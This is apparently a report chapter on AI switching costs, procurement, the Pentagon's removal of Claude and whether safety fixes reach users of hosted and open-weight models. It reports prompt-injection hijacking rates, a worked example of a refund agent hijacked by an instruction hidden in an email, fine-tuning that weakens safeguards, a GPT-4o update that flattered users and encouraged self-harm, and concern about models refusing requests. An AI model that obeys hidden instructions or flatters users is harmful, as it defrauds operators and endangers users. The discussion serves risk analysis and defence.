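A derivative model ties its maker to a base model for as long as the derivative is in use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted new derivatives on Hugging Face by base model. Qwen's share rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's Llama peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, puts the total number of Qwen derivatives at more than 100,000.

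A great deal of work therefore depends on one family of models, and the faults of a base model may pass to its derivatives. But developers can also switch quickly. In January 2024, European models, then almost all from the French company Mistral, made up 58 per cent of new derivatives. Two years later they made up 4 per cent. In Arthur's model, a lead of that size should have grown, but Mistral lost it to Llama within months, and Llama then lost it to Qwen. Switching was probably easier because developers had to retrain for every new generation anyway and could pick whichever base was best.

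Qwen's position is stronger than either predecessor's was, and Lambert and Brand expect its dominance to continue. Some developers also stayed with Llama, which still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives even though Meta had released few models in the previous year.

The counts cover new models, so they don't measure how many old ones are still running. Lambert and Brand include a derivative if its page lists a parent model and it has more than five downloads, which lets in hobby projects but leaves out models that companies keep private. Lambert and Brand also attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam. The figures are therefore better evidence of which models new projects build on than of how hard it is for a business to leave one.

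### Using several models at once

Using several models at once, known as multihoming, makes it easier to drop any one of them. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. Four popular apps, two for coding and two for chat, each used a mix of models, and customers adopted new releases within weeks.

Customers did not always switch readily between AI companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it took traffic from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while use of DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o did not noticeably fall. Customers also stayed with Claude at $3 per million tokens when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Fradkin suggests that they may have seen qualities that benchmarks miss, liked the brand, or used coding tools that worked better with Claude. If they stayed because of the tools, they faced a switching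 cost. The mix of models within an app may also exaggerate how many people use several models, because each user may stick to one.

People who only chat with an AI model switch easily because they have little to move except their habits and old conversations. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82.4 per cent of 170 active users had used at least two models and 52.9 per cent at least three, though the survey sample was unusually keen on technology.

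OpenRouter's later traffic suggests that developers can be slow to act on a clear advantage. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models handled about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models with about 90 per cent of their performance cost $0.23. Most of the move to open models came only in 2026, so many customers passed up a large saving for months even though switching was easy, perhaps because the open models were still weaker. They would probably take longer to respond to a difference in safety, which their bills would not show.

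Some users don't switch to the newer version of a model they already use. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports a sample of requests to hosted open-weight models in which DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together received more requests than the newer V3.2. Moving to a later version in the same family is among the easiest changes a user can make. CAISI had found a version of R1 very easy to hijack, so this inertia may leave some users exposed to avoidable risks even though they are not locked in.

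### Can coding agents do the work?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI agents to drive switching costs towards zero. They argue that companies stay with an old payroll or accounting system mainly because moving is a hassle. Somebody has to transfer the records, reconnect other software and check that payments still go through. These tasks have clear measures of success, so agents could do them from start to finish and run the old and new systems in parallel until the new one is stable. The remaining barriers would be data that a company cannot export and business partners who refuse to move.

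Catalini and colleagues similarly conclude that a firm can treat open AI models as interchangeable and switch to better ones as they arrive, provided the firm owns the tests and monitoring around them. Common API formats and routing services like OpenRouter already make part of this possible.

Agents have already done migration work, though most examples involve ordinary software. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how a team used them to move thousands of programs and other users of its datasets to new versions, saving an estimated 10 weeks of engineering. Engineers at the monitoring company Datadog used Claude and Cursor to help move a live routing system to a new database. In *How we migrated a live routing system using AI-assisted refactoring*, Wakim stresses that the models relied on engineers, who supplied the old version of each piece of code, the new database design and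 a test that the new code had to pass.

Datadog also ran the old and new systems side by side, with a separate program that compared their answers and raised an alarm if they differed (InfoQ (2026)). That works for a routing system because both versions should give the same answer. Two language models will rarely write the same email, and both emails may be fine. Firetiger and Lindy automated the rewriting of prompts, which is closer to what changing models requires, but Lindy still needed real users to find out that Kimi was unsuitable.

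Catalini and colleagues' theory also implies that the last part of a migration, checking the new system, will stay expensive. They argue that the cost of doing a task falls much faster than the cost of checking it, because checking depends on people's time and experience. They also warn that using one AI system to check another can create false confidence if both have the same blind spots. So agents may soon rewrite a hospital's prompts for almost nothing, while showing that the new model is safe remains slow. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 jobs, the hospital would need to run about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure, with somebody able to recognise one.

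Coding agents could create another kind of dependence. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects new path dependencies as AI systems produce more of the world's software, because control over the means of producing it becomes more valuable. A company whose agents wrote and maintain its toolchain might struggle to replace them, even if it could easily replace the model.

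### When a safer system is worth the move

Suppose that moving to a safer system costs a company $900,000, and that the new system then costs $200,000 a year more to run. Over three years it spends $1.5 million, or $500,000 a year, so the move pays only if it avoids losses of at least that much each year. If coding agents cut the cost of migration to $150,000, the figure drops to $250,000. The result also depends on how long the company expects to benefit:

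| Cost of migration | Losses to avoid each year, over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | $1,100,000 | $500,000 | $290,000 |
| $150,000 | $350,000 | $250,000 | $215,000 |

If most of the money goes on tests and interfaces that it can reuse, a company that expects to change models again next year has less reason to stay where it is than the first column suggests. The second row is a possibility rather than a forecast, because none of the examples above shows agents cutting the cost of a whole migration by five-sixths.

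Even if migration cost nothing, the extra $200,000 a year would remain. For companies that moved to save money, this difference in running costs can exceed the engineering cost of migrating. Firetiger cut its bill for three types of agent from about $606,000 a year to $231,000. If it decided that Claude was safer and went back, it would pay about $375,000 a year more at those prices and volumes, plus the cost of engineering.

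Before the AI startup Lindy switched from Claude to DeepSeek, its Anthropic bill exceeded its payroll for more than two dozen employees, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, has said he would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices (The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*). Lindy stays on DeepSeek because of price, which economists would not call lock-in.

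The company in the example also counts only its own losses. If half of the harm from a hijacked agent falls on customers who cannot recover the money, the safer system would have to prevent $1 million of harm a year for the $900,000 migration to pay for itself over three years. Lower switching costs would not make the company count its customers' losses.

They also make it easier to leave a safer system for a cheaper one. Unblocked cut the cost of each code-review call by 68 per cent by using GLM 5.2. CAISI found GLM 5.2 easier to hijack with tailored attacks than closed American models, so Unblocked may have accepted somewhat weaker protection to save money. The company judged the model on cost, speed and users' reactions to its comments, and a weakness to hijacking would not necessarily affect any of these.

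A ban on the safer system can make it harder to switch to that system later. Unblocked kept Claude connected as a fallback and still uses it for customers whose contracts restrict which models it may use, so it could return to Claude quickly. A company in a country where Claude is unavailable cannot keep such a fallback or compare the two models on live work, so it would have to start those tests after the restriction ended. This might add a few months for a firm with good engineers. A clinic with one part-time technician, no tests and a fine-tuned model from a contractor that has since closed might not be able to switch without outside help.

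## Government purchasing and national AI projects

A startup can adopt a new AI model once its own tests look good, but a government agency may also need a security approval, a new contract and retrained staff. Adoption should therefore be hardest to reverse in government. In 2026 the Pentagon took about seven months to remove Anthropic's Claude from its systems on the president's orders.

### How buying creates dependence

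Getting an AI system approved for government use often takes longer than installing it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. A rival with a better model could not compete for that work until it had passed the same checks.

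Slow approval also leaves agencies using older models. If an agency needs 18 months to approve a model and then signs a two-year contract, the model will be three and a half years old when the contract ends. With one month for approval and a one-year contract, it would be 13 months old.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Such an agreement binds the government less than it seems to, because the amount is a ceiling and federal agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience. But they still have to find and pay for a replacement. Low introductory prices can also draw agencies in. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 for a year. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, sellers make this kind of offer when they expect customers to find leaving expensive, though both companies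 may also have wanted the prestige.

Some approvals cover a whole product, not just the model inside it. A manufacturer that replaces the AI model in a medical device may have to ask the US Food and Drug Administration to review the device again, unless the agency has accepted a plan for such changes in advance. A hospital that bought the device has to wait for the manufacturer to make the change.

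Staff also get used to one model's faults. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American she worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. A forced change could therefore make work less safe for a while, even if the new model is better.

### Rules that keep an exit open

Governments can also use contracts to make it easier to switch AI vendors. In the main US rule, memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to guard against vendor lock-in through portable data and models, transfer of knowledge to their own staff, clear licensing terms and transparent prices. The rule applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from October 2025 and to renewals of older ones.

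An executive order of July 2025 added an unusual term to federal contracts for language models. If a model breaks the administration's rules against ideological bias and the supplier fails to correct it, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. A government could apply the same term to safety failures, which would make the supplier pay part of the cost of switching.

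M-25-22 does not cover national security systems, such as the classified networks on which the Pentagon ran Claude. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the military a different target, to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. His memorandum also required every Pentagon AI contract to allow "any lawful use".

The EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services, including public bodies, the right to switch providers since September 2025. A provider can ask for at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within another 30 days, or within seven months if it can justify the delay. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for switching. The Act probably covers most hosted AI models, but customers can take only their data, not the provider's model. A ministry could export its documents, prompts and past answers, but would still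 have to make another model work with them.

To switch models safely, an agency would need tests based on its own work, like those Firetiger and Lindy used when they left Claude. A contract could require the supplier to help build those tests and let the agency run a second model on them every year. The agency would then have a good idea in advance of how long switching would take.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

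Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The company said Claude was not safe for those two uses. The Pentagon insisted that the terms allow all lawful uses, and neither side changed its position.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declares the company a supply-chain risk |
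| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the Pentagon's designation |
| 8 June | The Pentagon is still testing replacements on classified systems |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules most of the government's measures unlawful |
| 10 September | The Pentagon's technology chief says about 90 per cent of the classified work has moved |
| 25 September | The Washington appeals court upholds the designation |
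| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

Trump allowed six months to phase Anthropic out of government systems, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. The Pentagon could not immediately stop using Claude because it was using the model in a war. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, built by the defence contractor Palantir. Maven was suggesting and ranking targets in Iran, according to Capital Brief, and it used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

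A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", but removing each integration and getting the replacement through security reviews took longer. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's formal blacklisting, but three months later Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

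Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had moved off Anthropic "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A BBC report of 5 October, published in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), said the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The Korean news site iNews24, also citing the BBC, says the original plan was to finish by the end of August, but the removal ran late because Claude was in so many systems.

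In July the Air Force's research laboratory gave its contractors until 1 September, earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline, to find and remove all Anthropic products (TechNews, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*, 2026). Contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon (MeriTalk), but a small contractor might well drop it altogether to avoid maintaining two systems.

### What the courts decided

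Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin found in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos while calling the company a threat. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

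The Washington appeals court ruled for the Pentagon four weeks later, two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail (Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Lin had found that Anthropic had no back door into models the military was running. But a model can also refuse a request because of its training. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

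On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it. But even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon doesn't have to buy Claude again. Anthropic would have to persuade it to add a fourth supplier when it already has three that work. So a restriction could have a lasting effect on what the military uses even if courts later find it unlawful.

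### Switching when there is no choice

Seven months is quick for the Pentagon, where Kahn says even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". It helped that the Pentagon already had other suppliers, having signed agreements of up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025. It also helped that, according to Kahn, the military used Claude mostly like a chatbot on top of existing software, which is easier to replace than an agent that runs a whole process. A small country's health ministry would not face the same security reviews, but it would have fewer engineers, and three of the world's largest AI companies would not be competing for its business.

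The order also settled whether to stop using Claude. Three days earlier, Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities", and an agency weighing the costs of switching for itself might have kept the model for years. High switching costs don't prevent a fast exit if someone powerful enough is willing to accept them. It is hard to say how high they were in this case, because Michael gave dates but no cost figure.

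Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so his assessment is not independent. One official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, but blamed the difference on the government's own platform, which had no API and did not let staff build agents.

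Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. With several suppliers already approved, the Pentagon should find it easier to drop a supplier next time.

The Pentagon dropped Claude to avoid a safety restriction rather than to get a safer system. The restriction was only a contractual promise. Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or see how the military used the model, so dropping Claude removed no technical safeguard. OpenAI added limits on surveillance to its own Pentagon deal after a public backlash. The episode doesn't show whether the replacements are better or worse aligned, but it does show that a powerful customer can demand fewer restrictions, as well as more safety, by threatening to leave.

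### When the buyer cannot threaten to leave

Most public bodies have less bargaining power than the Pentagon. Burnat and Davidson's model, in which a high switching cost leads the vendor to do less to prevent harm, shows how this could affect safety. It has three steps:

1. The vendor decides how open its product is to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm.
2. The customer buys if the product meets a minimum standard of openness, which the purchasing rules set. It then decides how closely to monitor the product.
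3. Harm either occurs or does not. Openness and monitoring both make it more likely that somebody finds evidence, and the vendor expects to pay a penalty if harm occurs and there is evidence of it.

A customer with evidence can recover part of its loss, for example by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. Burnat and Davidson write the share it recovers as δ/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the switching cost and δ is the share it would recover if switching were free. In their example δ is 1, so the customer recovers half of its loss when *s* is 1 and a tenth when *s* is 9. It also monitors about a third as much at the higher switching cost as at the lower one.

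The vendor never makes the product more open than the rules require, because extra openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely. Two products can therefore have equally good paperwork and very different risks of harm. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, meaning the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

The first and last two results below come from solving their equations for other values:

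| Switching cost (*s*) | Minimum openness | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| So high that leaving is impossible | 0.2 | 42% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 27% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 21% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 19% |

In this example, demanding more openness before the purchase reduces harm slightly more than making it free to leave the vendor afterwards. Different numbers could reverse that order, but it makes sense for an agency to use its bargaining power before it signs, as long as its demands are not so strict that the vendor refuses to sell.

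The model also assumes that the customer is harmed. If all the harm fell on other people, the customer would have no reason to monitor, and the chance of harm would be 42 per cent however easy it was to leave. A police force that buys a surveillance system may be close to that case. Portability clauses would do little for the people it watches, who would need independent audits or a right to compensation.

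Burnat and Davidson build in their central effect by assuming that switching costs reduce what a customer can recover, rather than deriving it from bargaining between the vendor and the customer. Their model has one vendor and one sale, so the vendor never loses future business because of a bad reputation. The customer can see how much the vendor spends on prevention but decides whether to buy based only on openness, whereas a real agency could turn down a vendor that spent too little. Burnat and Davidson have no data yet and suggest studying what happens when public bodies put contracts out to tender again or change provider.

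### National models on Chinese weights

Some governments sponsor their own AI models, often to serve local languages or to depend less on foreign companies. Most can't afford to train one from scratch, so they adapt open-weight models. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Rio de Janeiro have all used Alibaba's Qwen, but Singapore and the UAE depend on it less than Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest.

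AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first ones itself, then built later versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. It released a fourth-generation model built on Gemma in August 2025 and one built on Qwen a few months later, so Singapore was using two base models at once.

AI Singapore trained the Qwen version, which has 32 billion parameters, on about 100 billion more tokens of regional text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 2 × 10²² in total. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed would need about 13,000 hours, which would cost about $40,000 at $3 an hour. Alibaba had trained the base model on 36 trillion tokens, 360 times as many, which would cost about $14 million by the same arithmetic. Salaries, data and failed runs would add a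 great deal to both figures. Still, Singapore can afford to repeat its own training on another company's weights, so it depends on somebody continuing to publish good open models, but not necessarily on Alibaba.

In September 2025, the UAE's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the Abu Dhabi company G42 released K2 Think, built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In January 2026, the university released a second version built on its own 70-billion-parameter base model, so the newest version no longer relied on Qwen when Graylin and Rosenwasser gave K2 Think as an example about five months later.

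Rio de Janeiro is less likely to train its own base model, but it could repeat its training on another open model. Switching would cause little disruption if the city has only published the weights. But if its clinics and tax office have connected their software to the current model, each would have to test the replacement.

A national model can also make switching easier for the organisations that use it. If ministries connect their software to a service run by AI Singapore, AI Singapore can change the base model once and test it for all of them, as Anysphere could for users of its Cursor coding tool. But a government that has invested money and its reputation in a national model may tell its agencies to use it even when a safer one is available, much as South Korea required its banks to use approved certificates long after browsers had good built-in encryption.

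## Can safety be improved without changing systems?

A clinic that can't afford to switch AI systems may still be able to make its current one safer. The argument's fourth premise is that such upgrades will fall short for users who don't switch. The premise looks weak for most faults in hosted models, because the provider can repair them and eventually shuts down the old version. It is stronger for altered copies of open-weight models, which may never receive the developer's fixes.

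### Four routes to a safer system

An upgrade can improve a system's alignment, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking, or it can reduce the danger of what the system is able to do. Users can get one in four ways:

| Route | Who acts | What may break | Main cost | What it can improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update to a hosted model | Provider | Prompts and software that suited the old behaviour | Retesting | All four |
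| Same developer's next version | User | Prompts, settings and fine-tuned parameters | Retesting, often retraining | All four, if the developer has worked on them |
| Filters, permissions and monitoring | User or host | Legitimate work that the controls block | Setup, staff time and false alarms | Safeguards, and the harm from the other three |
| Another developer's model | User | Much of the toolchain | Weeks or months of work, perhaps higher prices | All four, if the new model is better |

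Only outside controls leave the model itself unchanged, so they are usually the quickest to add.

### Why hosted models keep old faults

A hosted provider can undo a bad change quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). But the fault also came from an update, so central control can spread problems as quickly as repairs.

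How soon a fix reaches customers depends on where the provider makes it. A provider that screens requests on its own servers can apply a new filter to everybody at once, as Anthropic did with the classifier that ended the June suspension of Fable 5. But changing the weights creates a new version of the model, and many customers don't move to it because they have pinned the old one.

Pinning means asking for an exact version. A program that requests "gpt-4o" gets whatever OpenAI currently offers under that name, while one that requests "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" gets that version until OpenAI shuts it down. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common mistakes in software built on language models, treats not pinning as a defect, because the model's weights and safety filters could otherwise change without notice. A hospital that has spent weeks testing one version has good reason to pin it, but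 it then keeps that version's faults until it has tested another.

Microsoft, which sells access to many companies' models through its Foundry cloud service, doesn't change a model's weights after its preview stage. Customers on the standard service can choose to be upgraded automatically when a new default version appears or only when their current version retires. They can also refuse automatic upgrades, but then their software stops working on the retirement date.

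A customer can therefore keep an old hosted version only until the provider retires it. The table gives the retirement terms providers published in 2026, from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, AWS's *Model lifecycle* and similar notices by OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud.

| Provider | Notice before retirement | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised variants, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | Can shorten these for safety or legal reasons |
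| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Fable 5, released in June 2026, stays until at least June 2027 |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days | Most models retire 18 months after launch, sooner in a security emergency |
| AWS | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Applies to models launched since 7 September 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Announces a date once the next stable version is out | Blocks new access one month before |

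Customers often object when AI companies retire models. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, although its general policy is to give six. In one thread on the OpenAI community forum, a user complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". In another, a user asked the company to keep two old speech models because "familiar voices matter".

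An upgrade can also stop software from working. Recent Claude models reject a setting called temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, so a program that adjusts it gets an error instead of an answer. This is easy to fix, but somebody has to find every program that uses the setting.

GPT-4o shows how long a hosted model can remain available. Ordinary ChatGPT users lost it in February 2026, but business customers could use it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can use the August 2024 version through OpenAI's API until 14 January 2027. Microsoft will run customers' fine-tuned copies of that version until 1 October 2027, more than three years after its release, and OpenAI may sell some developers access to retired models for longer. But on Microsoft's government cloud, customers typically have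 only one version of a model at a time, except for a 30-day overlap when a new version replaces the old one.

Hosted models can therefore keep a known fault for months, and in unusual cases for about three years. Retirement prevents customers from staying on an old version for decades, though it doesn't guarantee that the replacement is safer.

### Why fixes do not reach open-weight copies

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it can't recall the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have downloaded. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading this open-weight model more than 3 million times a month. Developers of open-weight models can publish a corrected version, but they often don't know who has the old one.

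The problem is worse for derivative models. A company that fine-tunes a base model creates a separate set of weights, which a later correction to the base does not change. The company would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected base, and its users would then have to install the new version. If half of these companies released a corrected version within a year, and half of their users then installed it, only a quarter of all users of derivatives would get the fix.

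Software projects do not often replace their AI models. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 310 open-source projects that use AI models. Models changed in 14.4 per cent of the 2,814 steps from one release to the next, while ordinary software libraries changed in 38.1 per cent. Nearly nine in ten model changes were additions, and only 3 per cent were replacements. The typical project whose number of models grew ended up with twice as many as it started with.

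These figures exaggerate the difference between models and libraries. New versions of the same library account for 39 per cent of the library changes, and the comparison has no such category for models. Also, many of the models are small, older tools for analysing text, so companies may replace chatbots and agents more often. Still, if projects rarely remove the models they add, an unsafe one could stay in use long after its developers have stopped looking after it.

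The evidence about conventional software flaws is better. More than a quarter of secure web servers still supported export-grade encryption 15 years after the United States relaxed its export rules. Model files can have conventional flaws too, and some can run hidden code when a program opens them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched public code for 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged, mostly for flaws of this kind. It found 3,757 of them, or 22.1 per cent, in more than 5,000 software projects.

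One of these, a small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, appeared in 449 projects and had 24 fine-tuned derivatives, some of which used the same unsafe file format. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for common patterns in how developers used the flagged models, and none of these patterns included code that checked where a model had come from.

A mention in public code doesn't prove that anybody still runs the model, and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how long developers took to replace one. But safer file formats exist, and switching to one need not affect the model's answers. If developers don't make even this change, they will probably be slower to make one that requires retraining and retesting a model.

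### What derivatives inherit and lose

A derivative can inherit its base model's weaknesses. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested five fine-tuned versions of each of several base models and found that attacks developed on a base model worked best against its own derivatives. A weakness in a popular base model such as Qwen could therefore affect thousands of models made by unconnected developers.

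Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards that a model already had. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with eight related models that anyone can download. On a 100-point safety scale, the related models scored 4.9 points lower on average. The differences ranged from 17.5 points worse to 6.2 points better, and two models accounted for about four-fifths of the total loss. One of those two was the raw model from which Meta made the Instruct version, so later fine-tuning does not explain its lower score. Without it, the average loss was 3.1 points.

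Han and Takahashi found no average loss of safety in four models related to Qwen3-1.7B, but those models refused harmless requests more often. They did not choose the models in their study at random, and some came from people who had weakened the safeguards on purpose. We therefore can't use the averages to predict what will happen when a typical company fine-tunes a model.

Even harmless training data can have this effect. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on legal or cybersecurity material became easier to misuse while their general performance held steady. A company that tested only the quality of the answers would not have noticed the change. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a worst case in which the share of unsafe responses rose from single digits to 87 per cent, but the researchers had selected the training data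 most likely to cause problems.

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes base models that had not been trained to follow instructions and were then trained only to summarise text. They were much harder to hijack than ordinary chatbots, though attacks still sometimes worked. A clinic that only needs summaries might accept such a model, but could not use it as a general assistant.

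Measurements of these effects depend heavily on the test. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark or with the automated judge that scores the answers. Some fine-tuned models respond to dangerous requests with nonsense, which the judges score unreliably. Fine-tuning may change a model's safeguards, so it is safest to test them again afterwards, without assuming that they have become worse.

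People who hold a model's weights can also repair their own copy. Han and Takahashi made a small patch from the original Llama model and added it to each of the related models without further training. The patch raised the models' average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than they had lost, and had little effect on their general ability or on how often they refused harmless requests. The side effects were larger on the Qwen models. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch withstands attackers who adapt to it.

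Such a patch could reach users much faster, because one patch can work on many derivatives and users can install it without waiting for the derivative's maker. But users still have to know which base model they have and learn that the patch exists.

### Carrying fine-tuning to a newer base

When a developer releases a safer base model, a company can sometimes move its fine-tuning across instead of starting again. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) describes a simple method:

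new fine-tuned model = new base + (old fine-tuned model − old base)

Suppose one of the model's numbers was 0.50 in the old base and fine-tuning raised it by 0.03, to 0.53. If the same number is 0.48 in the new base, the company sets it to 0.51. It does this for every number in the model, which takes very little computing power. The result often performed about as well as a new base that researchers had fine-tuned in the usual way.

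This works only if each number has roughly the same function in both bases. That is likely if the developer made the new base by training the old one further, but not true if the developer trained the new base from scratch, as Meta did with Llama 3 after Llama 2. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) presents a way to train adapters (small sets of corrections to a base model) so that they still work after the base is trained further, but the method does not extend to a base trained from scratch.

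*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to overcome this limit. Two separately trained networks may contain similar parts in a different order, so the method rearranges the old changes to match the new base before adding them. The paper reports success on image and text tasks without extra training or data.

If these methods become reliable, companies will have less reason to stay on an old base. But good scores on a company's usual tasks would not show that the new base's safeguards still worked after the transfer. If the original fine-tuning weakened the old base's safeguards, the same changes might weaken the new base's too. The company might save the cost of retraining, but it would still have to test the new model for safety.

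### A customer-service agent that is easy to hijack

Suppose an online retailer has fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to answer customers' emails and issue refunds. The retailer then learns that the base model is easy to hijack. Somebody could hide an instruction in an email and get a refund for something they never bought.

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this base model in simulated banking, travel, workplace chat and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time. Telling the model to look out for attacks reduced the rate only to 14.8 per cent, and in the banking tasks attacks succeeded more often than before. When the researchers retrained the model to recognise attacks and gave it the same instruction, the rate fell to 1.1 per cent. In a second, much harder set of tests, attacks succeeded 60 to 68 per cent of the time against the original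 model and 17 to 22 per cent against the retrained one.

The retailer's fine-tuned model could be more or less vulnerable than its base. To keep the example simple, assume that the rates are the same, that the retailer faces 1,000 attempts a year and that each successful attack costs it $400. The retailer could retrain the model, or it could require a member of staff to approve any refund over $25. If staff catch every large fraudulent request and nobody can claim more than one small refund, its yearly losses are:

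| What the retailer does | Losses at the first tests' rates | Losses at the second tests' highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $68,000 | $272,000 |
| Adds a warning to the prompt | $59,000 | No result |
| Retrains the model and adds the warning | $4,200 | $86,000 |
| Limits automatic refunds to $25 | $4,200 | $17,000 |
| Retrains the model and limits refunds | $260 | $5,400 |

The limit works about as well as retraining at the attack success rates in the first tests and much better at those in the second tests, because it reduces the loss from each attack no matter how often attacks succeed. If staff spend two minutes on each of 20,000 larger refunds a year, that takes about 670 hours and costs $20,000 at $30 an hour. The retailer should also give the agent access only to the records of the customer it is answering, since a refund limit doesn't protect other people's addresses.

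Because the retailer runs its own copy, no provider can update the model for it. If it had fine-tuned one of OpenAI's hosted models, OpenAI could have added a filter on its servers, but improving the base model would not have changed the retailer's version. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models when it shuts down their base models. It is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers will be unable to train new models there from 6 January 2027.

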